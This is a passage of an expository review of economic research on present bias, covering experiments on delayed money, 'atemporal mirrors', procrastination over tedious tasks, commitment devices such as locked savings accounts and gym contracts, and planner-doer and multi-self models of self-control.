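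Of the 117 students in the main analysis, 48 per cent gave the same answer about those dates both times. Another 25 students had shown no fall in impatience on the first day but changed their minds anyway, so a one-day experiment would have missed them. Fifteen had shown changing impatience on the first day but stuck to their plans. Only three students fitted the textbook account, in which someone with constant standards favours immediate money on the first day and later reverses a patient plan for that reason. In a second version of the experiment, five of 59 students fitted it.

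Of the 61 students who changed their minds in the main experiment, 37 became more impatient and 24 became more patient, an imbalance that could easily be due to chance. Half of the 37 had chosen the immediate $100 on every line of at least one list, which Halevy thinks may reflect a shortage of cash. His test counts even a one-dollar difference as a change of mind. If differences of a dollar are ignored, the share of consistent students rises to about 60 per cent. The samples were small and the delays were only weeks long, but the results show that falling impatience is a poor guide to whether people will break their plans.

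### Sums that nobody has to wait for

People might also seem impatient because delayed payments are hard to value. To test this, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months, and "atemporal mirrors" of those payments, such as $50 shrunk 12 times by 4 per cent. A mirror is paid at once, but valuing it takes the same arithmetic. The mirror above is worth 50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.64. Preferences about time cannot affect its value, and anyone who misjudges it may lose money.

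Participants made 18 valuations of each type, with delays of up to seven years or up to 84 rounds of shrinking. In each valuation, they chose between the same delayed or shrunken payment and a series of simpler sums, and the point where they switched showed what the payment was worth to them. Participants could earn real money from the mirrors, but the choices about delays were hypothetical because few experimenters can promise a payment seven years away.

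The same hyperbolic pattern appeared in both tasks. Participants undervalued sums after a few rounds of shrinking and overvalued them after many, as if their impatience fell with each round. This apparent impatience fell 86 per cent as steeply as it did for real delays. When Enke and colleagues fitted the beta-delta formula to the mirrors, they recovered the true delta of 0.96 but got a beta of 0.85. In an ordinary experiment, an economist would take that beta as strong evidence of present bias, but the mirrors involved no waiting.

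People who valued a mirror highly also tended to value the corresponding delayed payment highly. The correlation was 0.34 after Enke and colleagues controlled for which problem people were answering. Other researchers have found a similar correlation between people's answers to identical questions about delayed money asked several months apart.

Two further results are hard to explain with present bias. The hyperbolic pattern was almost the same when the earlier payment was a month away as when it was immediate. The beta-delta formula does not allow this, because when both payments are in the future, beta applies to both and cancels out. People were also more impatient over two consecutive six-month periods, considered separately, than over the whole year. No discount function can produce this if value is proportional to money, because the discount for the year is the product of the discounts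 for its halves. The effect was about as large in the mirrors, which suggests that people react too little to the length of the interval.

### Doubt and difficulty

If the pattern comes from mistakes, it should be strongest when people doubt their answers. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how certain they were that a delayed payment was worth what their choices implied. Participants expressed some doubt about three quarters of their decisions, and gave a different answer 60 per cent of the time when they saw the same problem again. As the delay grew from about one month to seven years, implied annual impatience fell by a factor of 4.5 in doubtful decisions but only by a factor of 2 in certain ones.

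Enke and colleagues estimate that errors account for at least 90 per cent of the fall in impatience, because the fall was only a tenth as large in decisions that showed neither doubt nor inconsistency as in the rest. That estimate is probably too confident, since doubtful and certain people may differ in other ways, including their preferences. Even in decisions people were certain about, the estimated beta was 0.87, compared with 0.72 in the others. The result does not depend on hypothetical payments, since the estimates were 0.95 and 0.85 when 500 people chose between real food-delivery vouchers.

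The experimenters also made the problems harder for 302 people by writing either the payments or the dates as sums, so that $40 became $(4\*8/2)+(8\*9/2)−12, and allowing them 25 seconds. Average uncertainty rose from 22 to 35 per cent, and impatience fell more steeply with delay. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the arithmetic from that of the time limit, but neither should change how much a person dislikes waiting.

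A change of wording can have a similar effect. *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026) studies the finding that people discount a payment less when they read its date instead of the length of the wait. If people applied a stable discount function, they would discount the payment equally under both descriptions.

One common measure of present bias seems to survive these criticisms. Experimenters ask people to choose between a payment today and one in six months, and then between a payment in six months and one in twelve. The wait between the payments is the same in both choices, so a person who reacts too little to its length should make the same error in both. Enke and colleagues found that annual impatience was about 3 to 4 percentage points lower when they moved both payments into the future. This drop was unrelated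 to people's doubts, and making the problems harder did not increase it. In the mirrors the effect went in the opposite direction. This is reasonable evidence of a real attachment to immediate payments, though a much weaker one than the usual estimates suggest. But people made all these choices on a single day, so by Halevy's distinction the results don't yet show that anyone would break a plan.

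### Whether the mirrors measure confusion

Critics have objected that mirrors confuse people. The dispute so far concerns a companion study by Ryan Oprea about risk, which compared a 10 per cent chance of $25 with a mirror that paid 10 per cent of $25 for certain. Participants appeared to value the two in much the same way. But the formal critique, *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, points out that 75 per cent of them had made errors on the comprehension questions. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the median participant among the other 25 per cent valued the mirrors correctly but still departed from expected value in the lotteries. Oprea replied that the median summarises these data poorly, and that the answers of participants who made no comprehension errors are still clearly skewed towards the usual mistakes.

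Data Colada explains how confusion could create the pattern. People who answer at random usually land away from the ends of the scale, so they overvalue things worth little and undervalue things worth a lot. The same could happen with Enke and colleagues' mirrors. Suppose 80 per cent of people value every mirror correctly and the rest answer at random, averaging half the original sum. The average valuation is then 87 per cent of the original after one round of shrinking and about 13 per cent after 84 rounds. If we treat each round as a month, annual impatience appears to fall from 82 to 26 per cent, although no individual is a hyperbolic discounter. Careless people would also give middling answers in both tasks, which could partly explain why the answers are correlated.

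This objection limits what we can learn from the mirrors about careful people, but it doesn't make the usual evidence for present bias reliable. Random answers distort choices about real delays in the same way, so a beta estimated from the shape of those choices is unreliable whether the cause is difficulty or inattention. A better defence of present bias would show that people who understand the task still discount hyperbolically when they have to wait. The beta of 0.87 in the confident decisions somewhat supports this, and the 0.95 for vouchers supports it less.

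Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, question whether low confidence is a sign of error. In their experiments on risk, people often reported low confidence because the outcome was uncertain or because they liked the two options almost equally, not because they thought they had chosen badly. People chose the safer option in 78 per cent of their more confident decisions and 43 per cent of their less confident ones, so judging choices by confidence would, oddly, make risk-taking look like a mistake. The parallel between risky and riskless tasks weakened sharply among people who understood that the riskless ones involved no risk.

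These findings weaken the inference that people who doubt their choices are making mistakes, but they come from choices about risk, and they don't explain why harder sums make people discount more hyperbolically. In *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice*, Enke and Graeber also found that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. Some of them may have been nearly indifferent between the options and had little reason to refuse. Still, if an impatient sub-agent were firmly in control, they should not have followed the advice so easily.

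Ainslie offers counter-evidence from animals. They show hyperbolic patterns even more reliably than people do, although their choices don't require them to calculate percentages. In one experiment, rats chose larger, later amounts of sugar water more often when a single choice settled the next three trials. Complexity is therefore unlikely to explain all hyperbolic discounting. But the rats were choosing something to drink, so their behaviour is weak evidence about how people value a cheque seven years away.

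### How much of the money evidence survives

A meta-analysis of 86 studies suggests that present bias over money is real but small. After correcting for selective reporting, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, estimate an average beta of 0.938 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972). With that beta and a delta of 1, $110 tomorrow is worth about $103 today, so the average person would choose it over $100 today. She would reverse her choice only if the later payment were larger by less than about 7 per cent. Some people have a beta low enough for the classic reversal, but we should not expect it of a typical person.

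The true figure could be higher or lower. Studies that infer beta from the shape of the discount curve probably exaggerate present bias, for the reasons the mirrors reveal. Other studies may hide it by making "immediate" payments slightly late. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2021) examined 220 estimates from experiments in which people divide money between dates, and found that the delay before the "current" payment affected the estimates. *How Soon is Now?* tests this in an experiment in Kenya, in which some of the 494 participants received their same-day payments right after the session and others at the end of the business day.

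Money is also a poor test of impatience in principle. People do not consume $100 the moment they receive it, and anyone with savings or cheap credit can take the larger, later payment and still spend $100 today. For rewards other than money, Cheung and colleagues estimate a much lower beta of 0.75, at which $110 tomorrow is worth less than $83 today. Crawford describes a study in which 66 per cent of people chose a lowbrow film to watch that night but 29 per cent chose one for the second Tuesday ahead. In another study, 13 people in treatment for heroin addiction could buy an extra dose of a drug that reduces craving. Soon after a regular dose, they valued the extra one at $50 if they could have it that day and $35 if they had to wait five days.

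The money experiments therefore give little support to the idea of an impatient sub-agent. They show a modest preference for immediate payment, which a single agent with a beta slightly below 1 would also have, and few clear cases of people abandoning a patient plan because the money had become available. They also don't support the claim that people maximise a stable utility function. If Enke and colleagues are right, many participants may have had exponential preferences without choosing accordingly, and some lost money through arithmetic mistakes they could have avoided with a calculator. Unpleasant work is a better test, because people can't borrow or save it as they can money, and experimenters can ask them to choose again on the day the work is due.

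## Work put off until later: changes of mind and demand for commitment

Changes of plan about tedious work are easier to interpret than changes of plan about money, because nobody can borrow or save effort. People experience the tedium on the day they do the work, and the experimenter knows which day that is.

### Greek letters and Tetris

Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, recruited 102 people at Berkeley for a seven-week experiment with two tedious jobs. In one, participants copied rows of blurry, meaningless Greek letters by clicking an on-screen keyboard. In the other, they cleared rows in Tetris. One task of either kind took a little under a minute.

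In week 1, participants divided a budget of 50 tasks between weeks 2 and 3, separately for each job and at five exchange rates. At one rate, for example, each task they did in week 2 saved them only half a task in week 3. In week 2 they made the same decisions again, without seeing their earlier answers. The computer then picked one of the 20 decisions, and the participant had to carry it out. Everyone who finished the experiment received $100 in week 7, so the decisions affected their effort but not their pay. Participants also had to do ten tasks of each job every week before deciding anything, so they knew how dull the work was and couldn't avoid logging on by moving all of it to one date.

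Augenblick and colleagues analysed the 80 people who finished and whose answers varied with the exchange rate. In week 1 they assigned an average of 26.59 tasks to week 2. When week 2 came, they reduced this by 9.3 per cent, to 24.12. The estimated beta, the weight on everything that does not happen now, was 0.888. With this beta and the estimated costs of effort, someone who plans to do 25 tasks in each week at an exchange rate of one to one would do about 21.5 on the day and leave 28.5 for the following week.

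The same people also divided $20 between different dates, and their beta for money was 0.974 or 0.988, depending on which delays the estimate included. People who were present-biased about work were no more likely to have a low beta for money (the correlation was −0.05). If one impatient sub-agent produced both kinds of choice, we might expect the two biases to be correlated, although the betas for money varied so little that a correlation would have been hard to detect.

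About 56 per cent of participants were present-biased about work, but 29 per cent took on more work on the day than they had planned. The average cut also shrank when participants repeated the whole exercise in weeks 4 to 6. Over both rounds it was only 1.59 tasks, so in the second round it must have been less than one.

### Naive, sophisticated and in between

Some people who put work off know in advance that they will. Economists call a person naive if she expects her future self to stick to the plan, and sophisticated if she foresees exactly how far she will depart from it. A partially sophisticated person expects to depart from the plan, but by less than she actually will. In the beta-delta formula, a person's actual beta determines what she does, and her perceived beta determines what she expects to do later. The perceived beta is 1 for a naive person, equal to the actual beta for a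 sophisticated person, and between 1 and the actual beta for a partially sophisticated person.

Suppose a piece of work takes 10 units of effort on Monday, 12 on Tuesday, 15 on Wednesday and 19 on Thursday, the last possible day, and that beta is 0.7. On Monday, a naive person compares 10 with 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 and decides to do the work on Tuesday. On Tuesday she compares 12 with 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 and puts it off again. On Wednesday she compares 15 with 0.7 × 19 = 13.3 and waits until Thursday, when the work takes 19 units. A sophisticated person also waits on Monday, but on Tuesday she realises that she would put the work off on Wednesday. She therefore compares 12 with the 13.3 for Thursday and does the work on Tuesday, with 12 units of effort.

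Partial awareness may not help at all. With a perceived beta of 0.85, the person expects on Tuesday that she will do the work on Wednesday, because 15 is less than 0.85 × 19 = 16.15. She is wrong and works on Thursday, like the naive person. If someone had offered on Sunday to commit her to working on Monday, she would have seen no point, because she expected to work then anyway.

Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money*, measured both betas in an online experiment that 115 people completed. On three consecutive days, participants chose how many transcription jobs to do that day and on each remaining day, at wages from 1p to 9p per job. They also predicted some of their later choices, and could earn 20p if a prediction was within two jobs of the truth. All the money arrived on the evening of the third day, so comparing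 choices about the same day's work with those about later work gives the beta for effort, and comparing choices made on the third day with earlier ones gives the beta for money.

Participants chose 14 per cent fewer tasks for the same day than for a later one, though they had predicted a difference of 10 per cent. Depending on the method of estimation, the actual beta for effort was between 0.70 and 0.79 and the perceived beta between 0.80 and 0.88. The beta for money, between 0.95 and 1.09, was not statistically distinguishable from 1. About three quarters of participants correctly predicted the direction of their bias. They seem to know themselves fairly well, but as the example shows, a gap of this size between the actual and perceived betas can be enough to make a plan fail.

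### How large the bias is

In the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues, 29 of the 36 articles that estimated beta used money and only eight used effort. The type of reward accounted for most of the variation they could explain. But they also found modest selective reporting in favour of present bias, and correcting for this weakened the difference between money and other rewards. A common sign of selective reporting is that imprecise estimates lean to one side of the precise ones, when chance alone should scatter them evenly.

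In *Temptation*, Reddinger (2025) reports that published estimates of beta for effort from experiments of this kind average 0.89 before the correction and between 0.90 and 0.99 after it. The Berkeley figure is therefore typical of the published estimates, and the true average may be closer to 1. The meta-analysis by Cheung and colleagues, which includes other experimental designs, has a lower average of 0.82 for effort.

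Reddinger suspects that the usual method makes people look more patient than they are. Each decision in these experiments has only a small chance of counting, which at Berkeley was 9 per cent for each of the ten decisions people made on the day. A person may find it easy to choose hard work today if she will probably not have to do it.

To test this, Reddinger asked online workers to divide 360 rows of a zero-counting task between a Wednesday and the following Wednesday. They decided on the Monday before and again on the first Wednesday, and 180 workers finished the study. Some knew in advance which exchange rate would apply. Some learned, before deciding on the Wednesday, whether that day's decisions would count. The table gives each group's estimated beta and the chance that a given Wednesday decision would count.

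| | Exchange rate unknown | Exchange rate known |
|---|---|---|
| Day that counts unknown | 0.895 (10%) | 0.336 (50%) |
| Day that counts known | 0.775 (20%) | 0.281 (100%) |

The first figure is almost the same as the 0.89 that Reddinger says Augenblick and colleagues reported in the 2015 version of their paper, for both the main experiment and a replication. The last, 0.281, is very low, because a person with that beta gives work today more than three times the weight of work next week.

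Reddinger attributes the difference to certainty, but beta was almost as low when a decision had a 50 per cent chance of counting, and the two figures are statistically indistinguishable. Participants may have thought harder because the choice was likely to matter, or because they were considering one exchange rate instead of five. The two lowest estimates are also imprecise, because they rest on two decisions per person. With a standard error of 0.19, the result for certain choices is compatible with a beta of 0.6. Even so, 0.6 would be much lower than the usual estimates, and most everyday decisions to put off work are certain to count, so the experiment is worth repeating with more people.

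### Whether new information explains the changes of mind

A person can also revise a plan because she has learned something. Strack and Taubinsky (2026), in *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, argue that this possibility undermines most experiments in which people choose in advance and again on the day. One of their examples comes from a well-known study of snacks, in which about half of the choices made a week ahead were healthy, but only about a fifth of those made on the day were.

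Suppose a person has a 20 per cent chance on any given day of feeling gorged, in which case she prefers the healthy snack by 5 units of utility. Otherwise she prefers the unhealthy one by 1 unit. A week ahead, the expected advantage of the unhealthy snack is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 5 = −0.2, so she orders the healthy one. When the day comes, she has an 80 per cent chance of switching, even though she has a stable utility function, correct expectations and no present bias. Plans to work could fail in the same way if putting work off is usually slightly convenient but occasionally disastrous.

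Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. When options lie on a single scale and a person likes them less the further they are from her favourite, revisions rule out a time-consistent maximiser only if there are two options that she ranks one way in advance and always ranks the opposite way on the day. Experiments rarely produce this pattern. In an example close to the Berkeley results, workers plan to do 50 per cent of a job in the first period but do 45 per cent on average. Strack and Taubinsky show that these data can imply a beta anywhere from 0.15 to 8.17, depending on what the workers learn between the two decisions and how quickly the cost of effort rises.

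The proof shows only that information could explain the revisions. To explain them fully, people would need many small reasons to postpone and a few large reasons not to, with Greek letters and Tetris as well as with snacks. That seems a strange coincidence, whereas present bias predicts the direction of the change in every case. But the objection makes the exact estimates much less trustworthy. Strack and Taubinsky also find that stable differences between people explain only a small part of the variation in revisions, which suggests that temporary circumstances matter a great deal.

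Asking people what wage they would need can help show whether new information explains why they postpone work. Suppose we ask people in advance what wage they would need to do an hour's work on Wednesday, and ask again on Wednesday. Some will be more tired than they expected and others less. If their expectations were correct on average, these surprises cancel out, so the average wage they ask for should not rise. This holds even if what they learn makes most of them slightly keener to postpone, as in the snack example.

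Strack and Taubinsky show that time inconsistency can be measured when people can "price out" the options in this way, which is partly why Cerrone and colleagues varied the wage. Their estimate of 0.70 to 0.79 is therefore less vulnerable to the objection than the Berkeley estimate. It could still partly reflect participants underestimating how tiresome the work would be, although practice tasks on the first day should have limited that.

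### Paying to restrict oneself

Someone who merely expects to learn something useful before the day comes has a reason to keep her options open. Demand for commitment devices, which restrict later choices, should therefore help distinguish present bias from changing circumstances.

Augenblick and colleagues offered participants such a device in week 4. They could give a 90 per cent chance of counting to either the plan they made that week or the decision they would make a week later. When the choice was free, 47 of the 80 (59 per cent) chose commitment by favouring the plan. When there was a price, most people apparently chose whichever option left them with more money, as 91 per cent preferred flexibility when commitment cost 25 cents and 90 per cent preferred commitment when flexibility cost 25 cents.

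Forty-seven of the 80 people chose to commit, a split that tossing coins could easily have produced. But in the first round, those who committed had cut their same-day work by 3.58 tasks on average, compared with 0.89 for the others. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and it is what we would expect if some of them understood their own present bias. Their refusal to pay for commitment is weaker evidence than it looks, because 3.58 tasks take only about three minutes, and settling when to do that much work may not be worth 25 cents. Strack and Taubinsky reply that the data on commitment barely narrow the range of time preferences that could explain the results.

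*Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, by Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, reports an experiment in which a rural bank in the Philippines offered 710 clients a savings account that barred withdrawals until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen themselves. The account paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary one, so clients who only wanted to save did not need it, yet 202 of them (28.4 per cent) opened one. Of these, 167 also paid a small fee for a locked money box to which only the bank had the key.

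After twelve months, clients randomly selected for the offer had increased their savings by 411 pesos more than the control group. This was about $8, or 81 per cent of clients' average savings before the experiment. The average increase includes the majority who never opened an account, so the effect on those who did was probably several times larger. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed falling impatience were more likely to open an account. The pattern among men was similar but not statistically significant.

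Some of the effect may have come from other features of the account. Clients wrote down a goal, most often a celebration such as Christmas or a birthday, and Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge that labelling money for a purpose may lead people to save more. A locked account also gives people a good excuse to refuse relatives who ask for a loan. Still, the labels do not explain why people accepted the restriction, and the link with women's answers about waiting is some evidence that self-control was part of the reason.

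Commitment can also make people worse off. *When Commitment Fails* describes another experiment in the Philippines, in which people agreed to save in regular instalments and set their own penalty for stopping. Savings rose considerably on average, but 55 per cent of clients defaulted. The penalties may have been too small. A partially sophisticated person knows that she needs some incentive to continue but underestimates how much, so she sets a penalty that is too small to keep her saving but still hurts when she defaults. People who scored higher on measures of sophisticated present bias were less likely to default, as this explanation implies, but they were also less likely to take up the contract.

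Evidence on deadlines, perhaps the most familiar commitment device for work, is disappointing too. In a well-known study, Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that evenly spaced deadlines helped people finish their work and do it well. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* repeated one of their experiments with adults at a large American university and found that changing the deadlines had a negligible effect on performance.

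### What gym members expect of themselves

Exercise takes effort now and brings benefits later, like the work in these experiments, and people make decisions about it for years. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier studied the contracts and daily attendance of 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England. Members who paid a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 per visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 per visit. Over their whole membership, they paid $1,400, about $600 more than they needed to.

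A sophisticated person might pay this premium deliberately, because the flat fee makes each visit free and so makes her more likely to go. But members predicted 9.50 visits a month and made only 4.17. At the predicted rate, passes would cost $95 a month, more than the standard fee of $85, so the contract made sense given what members expected of themselves. Members also took an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit to cancel.

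Members' behaviour under two types of contract also suggests naivety. The monthly contract renewed automatically until the member cancelled, whereas the annual one expired. Monthly members paid extra for the freedom to leave at any time, yet they were 17 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year. Naive present bias would explain this, because cancelling is a small chore that members can always put off until next month. DellaVigna and Malmendier note that people may instead overestimate their future efficiency, and that pressure from sales staff could explain most of the findings, though not the mistaken predictions. Whatever the cause, these members did not choose the best contract for the number of visits they made.

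In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) report an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym in the American Midwest. Participants chose between $80 for certain and $80 only if they went to the gym at least a given number of times in the next four weeks. The second option can never pay more than the first, so the only reason to take it is to motivate oneself. For a minimum of 8 visits, 64 per cent took it, compared with 49 per cent for 12 visits and 32 per cent for 16. Telling people about their past attendance, and about members' tendency to overestimate future visits, made them less willing to take these contracts. This is the opposite of what we would expect if members were partly naive, since learning about their weakness should then make them want commitment more.

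Carrera and colleagues also offered people $80 on condition that they went to the gym fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27 and 34 per cent accepted. About half of those who took contracts to go more often also took contracts to go less often, and it is hard to think of a self-control problem that would require both. The simplest explanation is that many people misjudged the contracts or liked saying yes to an offer. Such mistakes inflate apparent demand when few people want a commitment device. If 5 per cent want it and 10 per cent of answers are wrong, about 14 per cent will take it.

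A person who knows her weakness may sensibly refuse commitment because future costs are uncertain. Suppose a visit to the gym brings later benefits worth $8, and its immediate cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $10. In advance, a member wants to go whenever the cost is below $8. With a perceived beta of 0.8, she expects to go only when it is below 0.8 × 8 = $6.40. She therefore expects to go on 64 per cent of days, at an average cost of $3.20 a visit, for an average gain of 0.64 × (8 − 3.20) ≈ $3.07 a day. If she forced herself to go every day, the average gain would be 8 − 5 = $3.00. Commitment would get her to the gym on days when she would wrongly stay at home, but it would also make her go when the cost exceeds $8.

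A contract with a penalty is less attractive still, because she may stay at home and pay. If she sees her weakness more clearly, she expects to pay more often, which may be why information reduced demand. The bank in the Philippines partly avoided this problem by releasing clients' savings after a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area.

Take-up of the gym contracts had little to do with how time-inconsistent people were or thought they were. This conflicts with the results from Berkeley and with those for women in the Philippines, and the gym study is much larger than the Berkeley one. According to Carrera and colleagues' model, people who took the contracts to go more often were $8 to $19 worse off on average, although people randomly assigned to the 12-visit contract made 3.51 more visits. We should therefore not treat a high take-up rate alone as evidence that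 people want to restrain their future selves.

But Carrera and colleagues found better evidence of that wish by asking what people would pay for a higher reward per visit. Suppose a member expects to go 8 times in four weeks, or 9 times if the gym pays her $1 more per visit. If she doesn't want to change how often she will go, the extra dollar is worth about $8.50 to her, since she expects to collect it between 8 and 9 times. If she would give up $10 for it, the remaining $1.50 is what she would pay to make herself go once more. Mistakes matter less here because some people will overstate the value and others will understate it, and these errors tend to cancel in an average.

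On this measure, participants valued an extra future visit at between $1.78 and $3.00. The information that had reduced their interest in the contracts increased this amount. Carrera and colleagues estimate an actual beta of 0.55 and a perceived beta of 0.84, so participants recognised only part of their present bias. But they were willing to pay to change their later choices. A time-consistent maximiser has no reason to do this, and some economists describe it as one self constraining another.

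## The planner and the doer: models of several selves in one person

When gym members pay to influence their own future visits, one part of them seems to be managing another. Economists have modelled this idea in several ways. The choice matters because only some of the models predict that people will break their plans, and a model with a single self can reproduce much of what the rest predict.

To compare them, consider a saver who has $300 to last three months and earns no interest. Spending c dollars in a month gives her a utility of ln c, the natural logarithm of c, so each extra dollar adds less than the one before. If she cares equally about the three months, her best plan is to spend $100 in each.

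### A planner who sets rules

According to Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin developed the first economic model of this kind, which they published in 1981. It divides the saver into one planner, who cares about all three months, and a series of doers, who each care only about the month they are in. The planner wants to maximise

ln c₁ + ln c₂ + ln c₃,

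but the first doer controls the money in month 1 and would spend all $300. In an early version of the paper, Thaler and Shefrin (1977), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, compared the person to an organisation. The planner resembles an owner who has to manage employees with interests of their own.

The planner can restrain the doer by making spending less pleasant. Suppose the planner creates guilt that reduces the doer's utility to ln c − θc. The doer then stops spending at c = 1/θ, so a θ of 0.01 brings spending down to $100. But the guilt lowers utility by 0.01 × 100 = 1 unit in each month that the planner uses it. If the planner could enforce a monthly limit of $100, it would achieve the same result without the guilt, but the saver couldn't repair her car if it broke down in month 1.

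The model was meant to explain why people use savings accounts that restrict withdrawals, like the locked accounts in the Philippines. Embrey reports the main criticism, which is that nothing in the model explains why the saver changes from all planner when she opens the account to all doer when she reaches the shops.

### Bargaining with later selves

Robert Strotz, who proved that only exponential discounting preserves plans, treated a person's selves at different dates as separate decision-makers who all care about the future to some extent. *Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) describes his three types of person. A spendthrift doesn't foresee that her later selves will change her plans. A precommitter binds herself to her first plan. A thrift foresees the changes but cannot bind herself, so she chooses the best action given what her later selves will do. If every self does this, their choices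 form an equilibrium, in which no self would gain by changing her action alone.

This foresight does not always help. If a reward grows with waiting, a thrifty person may take it too early because she expects a later self to give in before it has fully grown. A spendthrift who wrongly trusts her later selves may wait longer and end up with more.

George Ainslie, whose hyperbolic discount curve produces preference reversals, thinks successive selves can do better by striking a kind of bargain. Suppose the saver can, on every monthly payday, either buy a treat worth 6 at once or save for something worth 10 a month later. She discounts hyperbolically, with a k of 1 per month. The table shows what each option is worth to her today, for this payday and the next three.

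| Payday | Treat | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6 | 5 |
| In one month | 3 | 3.33 |
| In two months | 2 | 2.5 |
| In three months | 1.5 | 2 |

She would like to buy the treat today and save on the other paydays. Her later selves will each feel the same about their own payday, so without some agreement they will all spend. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each self does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off than if they had all saved.

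The selves never meet, so they cannot negotiate. In Ainslie's account, they are connected because the saver treats today's choice as a precedent. Suppose that saving today raises the probability that she saves on each of the next three paydays by p. She then gains p × (0.33 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.33p and loses 1, so she saves if p is above 0.75. Counting further paydays would lower this threshold. The account also explains why people prefer rules with sharp boundaries. A lapse is easy to recognise under the rule "save every payday", whereas "save unless there is a good reason not to" gives every self an excuse and makes the precedent less valuable.

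The bargain depends on today's choice affecting later ones, perhaps because keeping one resolution gives her more reason to trust the next. If saving is only a sign of a thrifty character, she has no reason to save for the sake of the sign, because buying the treat would not change her character. The bargain could also unravel if she knew which payday was the last, since her final choice would set no precedent.

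Benhabib and Bisin (2002), in *Self-Control and Consumption-Saving Decisions*, point out that economists usually solve such games by assuming that each self responds only to present circumstances, such as the money left, and not to what earlier selves did. They object that this assumes away any internal self-control. The assumption rules out this kind of bargain, because a precedent can only work if later selves respond to it.

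### A long-run self who pays for restraint

In *A Dual-Self Model of Impulse Control* (2006), Drew Fudenberg and David Levine give the saver a short-run self who wants to spend everything now and a long-run self who can restrain it at a cost. In a simple version, the cost is γ times the utility that the short-run self gives up. If the saver has yₜ dollars at the start of month t, the long-run self maximises the sum over the three months of

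ln cₜ − γ(ln yₜ − ln cₜ).

With a γ of 0, restraint takes no effort and she spends $100 a month. With a γ of 1, she spends $150, then $100, then $50. The long-run self allows this because restraint takes effort, and because money saved in month 1 will tempt her again in month 2.

She foresees the whole sequence at the start and, unlike the spendthrift, follows it. But she would still pay to have her money locked away, because she only needs restraint when the money is within reach. With a γ of 1, three locked payments of $63 would be as good for her as $300 in her current account. Few people would accept that deal, so a realistic γ for spending money is presumably well below 1.

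The model can also explain why distraction weakens self-control. In an experiment by Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin, people memorising a seven-digit number chose chocolate cake over fruit salad more often than people memorising a two-digit number. If memorising and restraint draw on the same mental capacity, a longer number makes restraint harder.

Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self‐Control*, showed that the standard model's predictions depend too much on the timing of decisions, and change even if we only add periods in which nobody can act. Giving the short-run self some concern for the near future removes the problem. They also added a mental resource, so that how hard restraint is depends on how much self-control the person has used recently. This resembles the psychological theory that self-control weakens with use, which has since lost much of its support. When 23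 laboratories tested the theory together in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

In Benhabib and Bisin's model, an automatic process favours the tempting option, while a controlled process maintains the person's goal. Maintaining the goal lowers the person's utility by a fixed amount, b, so the controlled process overrides the temptation only if giving in would lower utility by more than b. The saver therefore gives in to small temptations and resists large ones. In Fudenberg and Levine's simple version, by contrast, the utility lost by resisting rises in proportion to the temptation. An experiment that varied the size of a temptation while holding its harm constant could help to distinguish the two models.

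### Sub-agents who share every decision

Several selves could take part in every decision, rather than one restraining another. In the discussion of money rewards, averaging two exponential discounters produced a preference reversal. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that this happens whatever numbers we choose. They studied groups such as households and committees, and suggest that the same mathematics applies to several motives within one person.

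Suppose the saver has two sub-agents with equal influence. One multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9 for each period of delay and the other by 0.5. Their joint weight on a reward is the average of their individual weights.

| Periods of delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient sub-agent | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 | 0.656 |
| Impatient sub-agent | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
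| Average | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.427 | 0.359 |

The pair prefers 10 units of utility now to 13 next period, because the 13 is worth only 0.70 × 13 = 9.1. But when choosing in advance, it prefers 13 in period four to 10 in period three, since 0.359 × 13 = 4.67 and 0.427 × 10 = 4.27. When period three arrives, the choice is the same as the first one, and the pair takes the 10. The pair reverses its choice even though the patient sub-agent preferred the 13 all along and the impatient one preferred the 10.

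As in the earlier example, the patient sub-agent dominates decisions about the distant future. The joint weight falls by 30 per cent between now and the next period, but by only 16 per cent between periods three and four. At long delays, the fall per period approaches the patient sub-agent's 10 per cent. Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted average of exponential discounters with the same utility function is present-biased if at least two of them discount at different rates. If the discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight after t periods is exactly 1/(1 + t), which is Ainslie's hyperbola with a k of 1.

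The pair might try to avoid this by agreeing to discount at the average factor of 0.7. That would be consistent, but it would sometimes overrule both of them. Consider an offer that adds 48 units of utility now, takes away 140 next period and adds 100 the period after:

- with a factor of 0.5, the offer is worth 48 − 70 + 25 = 3
- with a factor of 0.9, it is worth 48 − 126 + 81 = 3
- with a factor of 0.7, it is worth 48 − 98 + 49 = −1

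Both sub-agents would accept the offer, but a compromise between their preferences leads the person to reject it. Jackson and Yariv prove that if a smooth way of combining sub-agents' preferences is time-consistent and never overrules a unanimous preference, it must follow one sub-agent's preferences and ignore the rest.

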